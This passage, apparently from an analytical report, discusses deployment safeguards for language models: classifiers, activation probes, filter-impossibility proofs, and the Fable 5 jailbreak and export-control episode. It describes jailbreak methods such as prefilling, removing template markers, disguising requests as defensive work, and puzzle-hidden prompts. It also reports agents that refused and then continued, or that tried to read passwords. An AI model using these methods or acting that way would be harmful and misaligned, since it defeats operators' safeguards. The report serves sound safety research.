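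The savings in computing power are easier to establish. The final system needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the new design, because the previous generation in the comparison already had a rate of 0.073%.

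The last generation of classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this difference affects the comparison much, because the earlier work found that the strength of the whole system depends mostly on its classifiers. If they are right, the deployment layer matters far more than the choice of weights on the subjects it covers. But they assumed the earlier finding still held and did not retest it by putting the same classifiers around different models.

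### A filter that reads the model's activations

The probe complicates the division between weights and wrapper. For each token, it calculates a harm score from the model's activations a:

score = σ(w · a + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers learn w and b from labelled conversations. Like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, w is a direction in the model's activations, but the probe measures the activations without changing them. Averaging over recent tokens keeps one odd word from stopping a harmless answer.

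The measurement adds almost no computation because the model produces its activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

A probe can be counted as part of the deployment layer because the provider can remove it without changing the model's weights or any probability the model computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats probes as classifiers that reuse the internal features of a frozen model. Anyone who downloaded or stole the weights could run the model without the probe.

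But unlike a text filter, a probe depends on the model's weights, so it doesn't fit the formula for McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline, in which the filters see only the request and the answer. Because different models arrange their activations differently, as Gupta and colleagues showed, a direction learned on one model would usually be meaningless in another. A probe can also detect only what the model's activations represent. In Chua and colleagues' experiments on open models, requests disguised as programming tasks left hardly any harm signal by the time the model had finished processing them. A probe relying on that signal would miss such requests unless the signal returned while the model was generating its answer.

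Other filters reuse the model's own weights. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of a model's final layer to detect jailbreaks, and it outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. Such a detector still works as a filter because it classifies the answer but doesn't help generate it.

Probes help keep layers of defense from failing on the same attacks. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with those of an external classifier than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The pair of external classifiers was larger and used more compute but improved less, presumably because an attack that got past one was more likely to get past the other.

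Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool because an attacker can influence what a model writes more easily than what it represents internally. This is plausible, but the difference is only one of degree. Adversarial suffixes already shift a model's internal refusal signal through ordinary text, and McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues that evaded monitors of this kind.

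### A limit from cryptography

Wei and colleagues had argued that a safeguard needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a mathematical version of that claim. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only by doing a long series of calculations one after another, so that using more computers at once doesn't help. The classic example requires computing:

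r^(2ᵗ) mod n

This means squaring r, keeping the remainder after division by n, and repeating the procedure t times. The puzzle's maker makes n by multiplying two secret primes, and knowing them allows a shortcut. Cryptographers believe everyone else has to do all t steps.

In the proof, a harmful request sits inside such a puzzle within a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle, and the filter doesn't. Stated informally, the theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of hostile prompts with two properties:

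- the hostile prompts can make the model produce harmful output;
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the hostile prompts from the innocent ones.

The condition on speed is realistic because providers want filters that are cheaper than the model. A filter as powerful as the model would add cost and delay, and someone would have to make sure it was safe too.

The words "there exist a model" limit how far the theorem applies in practice. Ball and colleagues construct a model that finds puzzles and follows the instructions in them. They have not proved that any commercial model behaves this way, and they acknowledge that the behaviour may seem contrived. They argue that a filter imposed from outside, by someone who can't see the weights, ought to work on every model, so one counterexample is enough. They add that seemingly artificial weaknesses have led to real thefts, including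 one of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in 2016. Their argument is a good answer to a regulator who hopes to certify one filter for all models, but it has less force against a company that needs a filter for one model, which it can test and whose weights it holds.

A second theorem covers output filters, even those that run for longer than the model. It concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as the researchers' example of a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to the easy case, although they are harder to recognise when disguised.

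*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, adds a test with 1,097 published jailbreak prompts. As input filters, Llama Guard let 34% of them through and ShieldGemma 79%. The same filters then passed most of the models' answers to those prompts, though some of the answers may have been harmless. The results are a warning about two small filters that companies can download, but they don't confirm the theorem, because a filter can miss an ordinary jailbreak for many reasons unrelated to cryptography.

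Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes further than the result when it concludes that there always seems to be a way through any wall. The first theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Neither theorem covers a filter that reads the model's internals, and Ball and colleagues conclude that access from outside is not enough. This favours probes, because if a model did uncover a hidden request, the request would have to appear somewhere in its activations, where a probe would at least have a chance of detecting it. The theorems also leave open how much work it takes to find a jailbreak for a real system, and how often the provider would notice the attempts.

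### What filters cost an attacker

The practical argument for filters is that they make attacks slower, more expensive and less useful, even if some attack always remains possible. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the rise in expert effort that Davies described at roughly 40-fold. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that one automated approach had succeeded against both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. It advised providers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

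That advice depends on filters too. An attacker who has to try thousands of prompts against a classifier leaves thousands of flagged prompts in the provider's records, whereas a jailbreak that works on the first try may leave nothing unusual. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays people who find universal jailbreaks for its deployed classifiers and uses their attempts to test whether its monitoring detects them.

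Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult but harmless science questions, using two of the disguises that had worked against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other, on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%. An attacker without scientific training could not easily tell which answers were wrong. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

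Errors matter more when a project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues assume, from their most successful participant's results, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers were useful, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a universal jailbreak that works on the first question probably works on the other nine. Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks therefore makes sense, even though single harmful answers still get through.

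*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools would cost $58 for the weakest of four leading models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. One of the two strongest, Claude Fable 5, has its own classifiers. The estimates cover each company's safeguards as a whole, so they don't separate the effect of filters from that of refusal training. A cost of $14,000 would deter a lone amateur much more than a well-funded group.

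Developers can also repair filters quickly, as Quanta Magazine points out. But Anthropic built these classifiers for a few subjects, mainly weapons that can cause mass casualties, and on other subjects the model's refusal training may be almost the only defense. The jailbreaks that worked 86% of the time on unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also work just as well on any product that offered the same weights without the filters.

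## The same model as a chatbot, an agent and a developer interface

Anthropic's classifiers show that a deployment layer can stop attacks that would work on the model alone. A deployment layer can also create new ways to attack the model. Companies offer the same model as a chatbot, as an agent that operates a browser or other software, and through an API that lets developers write parts of the model's input. According to Davies, the way users access a model is one of the factors that most affect how hard it is to jailbreak. If a model refuses a request in one of these forms and carries it out in another, its weights alone can't explain the difference.

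### Giving a chatbot a browser

Kumar, Lau and colleagues published the best-known comparison, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, in October 2024. They wrote 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent. In 47, the agent had to write something harmful and send or post it. The other 53 called for a harmful series of actions, such as repeated attempts to log in to someone else's account. Each task had a chat version that asked for much the same thing without the browser. For 77 of the tasks, they built imitation websites so that the agents couldn't harm anyone.

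Eight models ran as agents through OpenHands, an open-source program that gives a model a text description of a web page and carries out the clicks and typing the model chooses. GPT-4o judged whether each agent had attempted the task. GPT-4o itself complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot but attempted 74 of the 100 tasks as an agent, without any jailbreak.

| Model running the agent | Plain request | After people reworded refused tasks | At least one of five methods |
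|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 65 | 74 |
| o1-mini | 24 | 84 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 70 | 75 |
| o1-preview | 13 | 63 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11 | 40 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 73 | 75 |

All eight agents ran on the same software, so the range from 10% to 74% must come mainly from the models. GPT-4o's jump from 12% to 74% is harder to interpret, because more than the interface changed. An agent's input is far longer than a typical chat message. To test whether length alone explained the jump, the researchers added about 25,000 tokens of code from a Wikipedia page before each chat request. Only Gemini became noticeably more compliant.

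The tasks also changed. Asking an agent to send a message isn't quite the same request as asking a chatbot to draft one, and many of the harmful action sequences consist of individually harmless clicks. The o1, Claude and Llama agents refused most of the writing tasks and failed mainly on the action sequences. Some agents wrote a refusal and then carried on with the task. One running on o1-preview declined several times to answer the security question on another person's account, then looked for a different question to answer.

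Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, tried to find out which parts of the agent software do the damage. They also used OpenHands. Their model refused every malicious request as a plain chatbot and followed 46.6% of them as a web agent. They then added and removed the agent's components and found three that made it more vulnerable:

- The software puts the user's goal in the system prompt, where a model normally finds its developer's instructions.
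- The model chooses one action at a time, so it may never assess the plan as a whole.
- The model sees the web page and its own earlier actions, and by trial and error it may come to attempt something it first declined.

Because the weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that deployment made a difference. Chiang and colleagues also suspect that models recognise imitation websites and treat the task as make-believe. If so, Kumar and colleagues' counts may be too high. The effect also appears outside browsers. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a study in which turning a model into a coding agent multiplied attack success by 1.6 on average.

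### Tool calls in newer models

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) still found the gap in February 2026, in six models that were then current. Agents act through tool calls, structured requests to other software, such as a request to look up a patient's record. The study gave the models simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law, and asked for things the rules of each field forbid. Only some of the requests used a jailbreak. The system prompt was neutral, included a safety reminder or encouraged tool use. The study used fixed rules rather than an AI judge to identify forbidden calls. The table shows the share of conversations without a forbidden call.

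| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

A few sentences in the system prompt raised GPT-5.2's rate of avoiding forbidden tool calls from 16% to 73%, with the same weights. Claude's rate changed least, which suggests that more of its safety comes from training. However, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of the conversations with a neutral prompt. Among conversations with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about them. This conclusion is too harsh, because counting only conversations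 with a call excludes those in which a model correctly refused and made no call. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data also counted as forbidden, so most conversations with a call were bound to count as failures.

When Claude failed, its written reasoning usually showed that it had noticed the problem (in 222 of 254 failures, by a rough keyword count). In one case the model identified the request as a jailbreak but still tried to read four passwords and keys, because it reasoned that the tools' access controls would decide what was allowed. The controls blocked the attempt, but it would have succeeded in a system without them. When an agent assumes another layer will catch its mistakes, the layers are less independent than they look.

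Software that blocked forbidden calls didn't measurably reduce how often the models attempted them, but it did reduce how often personal data ended up in an answer after a forbidden call, by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap between chat and tools more directly. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matching chat and tool versions, tried them on five open-weight models and calculated:

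divergence = requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call ÷ all requests refused in chat

Alibaba's Qwen3-14B refused about 289 requests in chat, but once it had tools it made a forbidden call on about 150 of them, or 52%. For the other models, this rate ranged from 10% to 29%. Qwen's refusals in chat were a very weak sign of safety, since the figures imply that it also made a forbidden call on about 62% of the requests it hadn't refused. Refusals were a stronger sign for Llama-3.1-70B, which made a forbidden call on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat and 48% of those it hadn't.

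The researchers also measured activity along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. This activity was lower in four of the five models when tools were available, and lower activity predicted forbidden calls in all five. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the forbidden calls, but less than half in most models. It usually did so by stopping the model from calling any tool, not by making its calls safer. The interface therefore weakens the internal signal for refusal, but this only partly explains the forbidden calls.

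All of these models now have successors, and neither 2026 study repeated Kumar and colleagues' browser tasks. The results show that the gap lasted into 2026, but not whether it narrowed.

### How a chat template marks the speaker

Developers have more control over a model's input than people who type into a chat window, including some control over the chat template. The template's last marker opens the model's turn. Refusal training used text in this format, so the model learned that a refusal is likely when a harmful request comes before that marker. Without the markers, the model may treat the same request as an unfinished document and continue it.

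In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how much refusals depend on this format. They sent 520 harmful requests to eight models in the normal format, then with the markers removed, and then with the beginning of a compliant answer already in the model's turn. For the last test, they prepared five openings per request. A version of Llama Guard judged the answers.

| Model | Normal format | Markers removed | Answer already begun |
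|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 95.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | not possible | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | not possible | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | not possible | 48.1% |

Having some markers mattered more than which ones were used. When the researchers replaced Llama 3's template with one from OpenAI, the model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of the requests. Vicuna was less robust, giving harmful answers to 37.9%.

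Three entries are marked "not possible" because the APIs for Gemini and Claude gave the researchers no way to remove the markers. Those models' weights may have been just as vulnerable as Llama 3's, but the APIs kept the attack from reaching the weights.

### Prefilling as a product feature

Prefilling means supplying the start of the model's answer. Developers can use it to get output in a certain format by writing the first characters and letting the model continue. It also lets an attacker write the opening words, where refusal training has most of its effect. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer prefilling, but Anthropic's and Google's APIs both allowed it when Jiang and colleagues ran their tests.

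Kumar and colleagues tried prefilling on their Claude agents too. They reported the results separately from their main results, where an attacker could change only the user's message. Prefilling raised the success rate to as much as 90% for Claude 3 Opus and 99% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 11% and 22% for plain requests. Claude 3 Opus had resisted the other attacks better than any other model in the study. A ranking of models can therefore depend on which features testers let the attacker use.

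A provider can block this attack without retraining the model by having its API reject requests that contain the start of the model's answer. Open-weight models can't have this protection because their users control the whole input.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. To avoid interference with the tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results reflect the weights more than an ordinary product test would.

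OpenAI (2025) tested jailbreaks by disguising each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The main score measured how well a model resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all resisted well, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI attributed most of that difference to mistakes by the automatic grader, which tended to mark down answers that redirected politely instead of refusing bluntly.

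The Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past, which o3 resisted better. Most of o3's failures involved encoded text, less common languages or several techniques at once. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that, in the other half of the exercise, Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more likely to cooperate with misuse.

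The companies relaxed only some safeguards and didn't report the same tests with all of them in place, so the results don't show how much protection the safeguards would have added. OpenAI also warned against treating the scores as exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models much better.

An interface can help a model resist jailbreaks, as one of OpenAI's tests shows. The researchers told each model to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to persuade it to do so. OpenAI's models can take instructions through a developer message as well as a system message. When the researchers used the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1, one of the weaker models on this test, rose above 0.75. OpenAI left those scores out of its main comparison because Claude had no equivalent. The developer message is part of the interface, but it presumably helps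 only because OpenAI trained its models to prioritise it over user messages.

### Faulty interface or missing training

The interface may cause these failures, for example by placing a user's goal where the developer's instructions belong or by letting an outsider write the start of the model's answer. Or it may only expose a gap in refusal training. Kumar and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that refusal training mostly uses short inputs and includes few tasks for browser agents, so it does little to prepare a model for such tasks.

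Comparing interfaces can't decide between the two readings, because both predict that the same weights will do worse in an unfamiliar format. An experiment could separate them by keeping the interface fixed and retraining two copies of the model, one on examples of an agent refusing harmful tasks and the other on the same number of refusals in ordinary chat. If only the first copy improved as an agent, the original training had not covered the agent format. If both improved equally, the original refusal training was probably too weak. If neither improved, the interface would be the likelier cause, perhaps because it splits tasks into steps that look harmless.

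Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy ran part of this experiment on seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters (*Before Retrieval Begins*, 2026). They gave each model a harmful request and the address of a relevant web page, which it could fetch with a tool. They then trained each model on 80 written refusals of other harmful requests and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved a tool. Three models became safer and still fetched pages for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

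| Model | Pages fetched for harmful requests before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% |

Refusals learned in chat can evidently carry over to tool calls, so the two formats aren't completely separate in the weights. The large gains for Hermes and Mistral-Nemo may mean only that those models had learned little refusal to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B still fetched the page about half the time, which fits the idea that chat examples alone don't cover tool use. The evidence is thin, because the researchers trained each model only once and the other four runs went wrong. Two of those models, for instance, also stopped fetching pages for harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues call for a comparison that hasn't yet been made, between equal amounts of training on written refusals, on tool decisions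 and on both.

They also show why such an experiment has to count more than tool calls:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Before any extra training, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to about 67% of harmful requests. It fetched the page for only 7.8% of them, a rate that alone would make it look very safe. It gave a harmful answer each time it fetched the page, and it also answered 64.5% of the remaining requests harmfully from memory. Training that merely discouraged tool calls could reduce the harmful answers that follow a fetch but leave most of those given from memory.

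The evidence is clearer for chat templates. Jiang and colleagues retrained Vicuna on examples of their own attacks, then tested it on other attacks of the same kinds, with the interface unchanged. After 20 passes through the data, the success rate fell from 40.4% to zero for requests without markers, and from almost 90% to 1.9% and 6.4% for the two simpler versions of prefilling. A safety reminder in the system prompt had left those two rates at 63% and 86%. Changing the weights could therefore teach Vicuna to refuse in these formats, which ordinary refusal training had not done. Retraining also lowered its score on a test of general conversation from 6.28 to 6.02, and nobody tested whether the improvement extended to formats missing from the new training data.

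Retraining is less promising for tasks that look harmless at every step, as many of the browser tasks did. For these, the agent software has to show the model the whole plan, or a monitor has to examine the full series of actions. The model's developer often can't make either change, because other companies build agents on its models through the API. Kumar and colleagues doubt that a developer can foresee every such use before release, and they think agent builders are better placed to find the risks in their own products. A developer that patches its chatbot may therefore leave the same weights exposed in products it doesn't control.

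## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards limited what it would do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two products have the same weights, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the deployment layer. Three days after the release, the US government restricted both products because of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5.

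### What the safeguards changed

Anthropic trained the shared model to decline dangerous requests. It also added classifiers around Fable 5, following the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++, in which a probe runs first and a separate language model second. When the classifiers block a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces, and the system notifies the user. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

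Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 show what the classifiers were guarding.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that turned Firefox flaws into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Steps completed towards exploiting Chrome's V8 engine | 78% | 40% |
| Open-source targets crashed without hints about the flaw | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

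Mythos 5 was ten times as successful as Opus 4.8 at turning browser flaws into attacks, but only slightly better at reproducing a flaw that someone had already described. Someone who got past Fable 5's classifiers could therefore get much more help than Opus 4.8 gives, or almost no more, depending on the request.

On the V8 test, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 is about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 ends up doing them. However, nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in this test. The classifiers also took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, and Fable 5 may have done some of the work by then.

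The safeguards lowered scores on harmless tests too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent testing, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. It also reports that on a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted.

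### The safety margin

Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. After the episode, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, authorised break-in tests | Block until Anthropic can verify users better |
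| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers block some requests it thinks are probably harmless. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and all harmful requests score above 60. A threshold of 60 would block them all until someone found a disguise that lowered the score by 20 points. With a threshold of 30, the classifier would still block disguised harmful requests, because they would score above 40, but it would also block harmless requests scoring between 30 and 60.

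Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the margin to sort jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request lies inside the margin and is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor. Before the launch, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

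These labels can be premature because they depend on what people have tried. In the example, a disguise that lowers scores by 40 points would look minor if its discoverer used it only on a request that scored 50, but it would also get a request scoring 65 past the classifier. Someone has to try the same technique on worse requests to know that a jailbreak is minor.

### The first public claims

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said the method got the model to continue after a refusal, which works on nearly all language models, but did not defeat the separate classifiers. The company also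 said that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

The security expert Bruce Schneier took the opposite view, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

Part of this dispute is over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic reserves the word for attacks that beat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. The broader definition also includes coaxing a model past its refusals into giving forbidden help, and in that case the failure is in the weights. The classifiers may not have been involved in some of these answers, since Anthropic does not list psychological manipulation, for example, among the subjects for Fable 5's new classifiers.

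Cybersecurity and chemistry also raise the factual question of whether the classifiers let through anything they should have stopped. Anthropic said a wider review of recent use found no such case, but only the company has the records needed to check.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, developed the jailbreak that led to the government's order. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received a copy of their report from Anthropic, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they presented the work as routine defensive maintenance, they got answers, which they turned into test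 scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Fable 5 had refused a request in one form and done closely related work in another, and Anthropic later described the technique as a way of bypassing its safeguards. Moussouris therefore goes too far when she denies that this was a bypass because defenders need this kind of help. Her stronger point is that the help was ordinary. A script that checks a repair may have to trigger the original flaw, as an attack does, so its purpose may not be clear from the text alone. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same argument about phishing emails.

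The exploit demonstration is harder to fit into Anthropic's account of a minor jailbreak, because Anthropic classifies exploit development as high-risk and says Fable 5 should block the automatic generation of exploits. But the demonstration was minor by the measure Anthropic used, which was how much it added to what weaker models could do.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and that at least five other companies had called by Friday morning. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals,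 inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both products down for everyone.

Anthropic and the administration describe that Friday differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models and offered no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports Sacks's account and that officials described the controls as a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered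 export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness".

The government has a serious argument. Officials regarded Mythos as more capable than any other model on the market, and Fable 5, which was available to the public, ran on the same weights. So even a small hole in the classifiers was evidence about how well they blocked much more dangerous abilities. Anthropic replied that the outputs were harmless, but this applied only to what Amazon's researchers had requested. That Friday, officials had little basis for judging what else the technique could elicit.

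But the government published no evidence that the technique went any further. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access with it. Experts quoted by CyberScoop said the research did not show anyone reaching the dangerous new abilities that worried the White House.

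Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company's strategy was to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no leading company could release a new model. Axios reported an official's reply that the same standard would not apply to other models because they fell short of the level Mythos had set.

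The directive also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass. This suggests that officials were worried about who could access the weights as well as the weakness in Fable 5's classifiers. Mythos 5 still returned first, when the government approved access for a group of US organisations on June 26. Vetting these organisations took the place of the missing classifiers.

### A repair that left the weights alone

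During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic made the repair entirely in the deployment layer and announced no retraining of the model. Users of Mythos 5 need the ability that the new classifier restricts. Retraining the shared weights to remove that ability would have damaged both products.

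Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. A user may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its safeguards block the request. The repair makes more sense as a way to stop people from using the technique to reach abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

The 99% figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic did not say how many variants it tried or how well the classifier handles new ones.

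Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models, tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's approval carries some weight because it belongs to the department that imposed the controls, but it is known only through Anthropic, which has a strong interest in reporting it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, which may explain why only Anthropic has reported the result.

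The government did not attribute its decision to the classifier alone. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risks. In a letter described by DW, he said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* also mentions that the company offered the government earlier access to future models.

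Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had warned that no one could block the behaviour without weakening the model for defence, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she said this had happened. The 99% figure, if accurate, shows that a classifier can stop the technique, which her first article had seemed to rule out, but the extra false alarms support the rest of her argument.

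Anthropic later changed its restrictions again. The system card for the successor model, Fable 5.1, says that the model blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5 but allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the kind of work for which Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak. Anthropic also narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, which it had made very broad so that it could release the model sooner.

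By contrast, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. This affects the model's weights, as does the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Opus 5 also has cyber classifiers.

### Other models had the ability, but did the jailbreak transfer?

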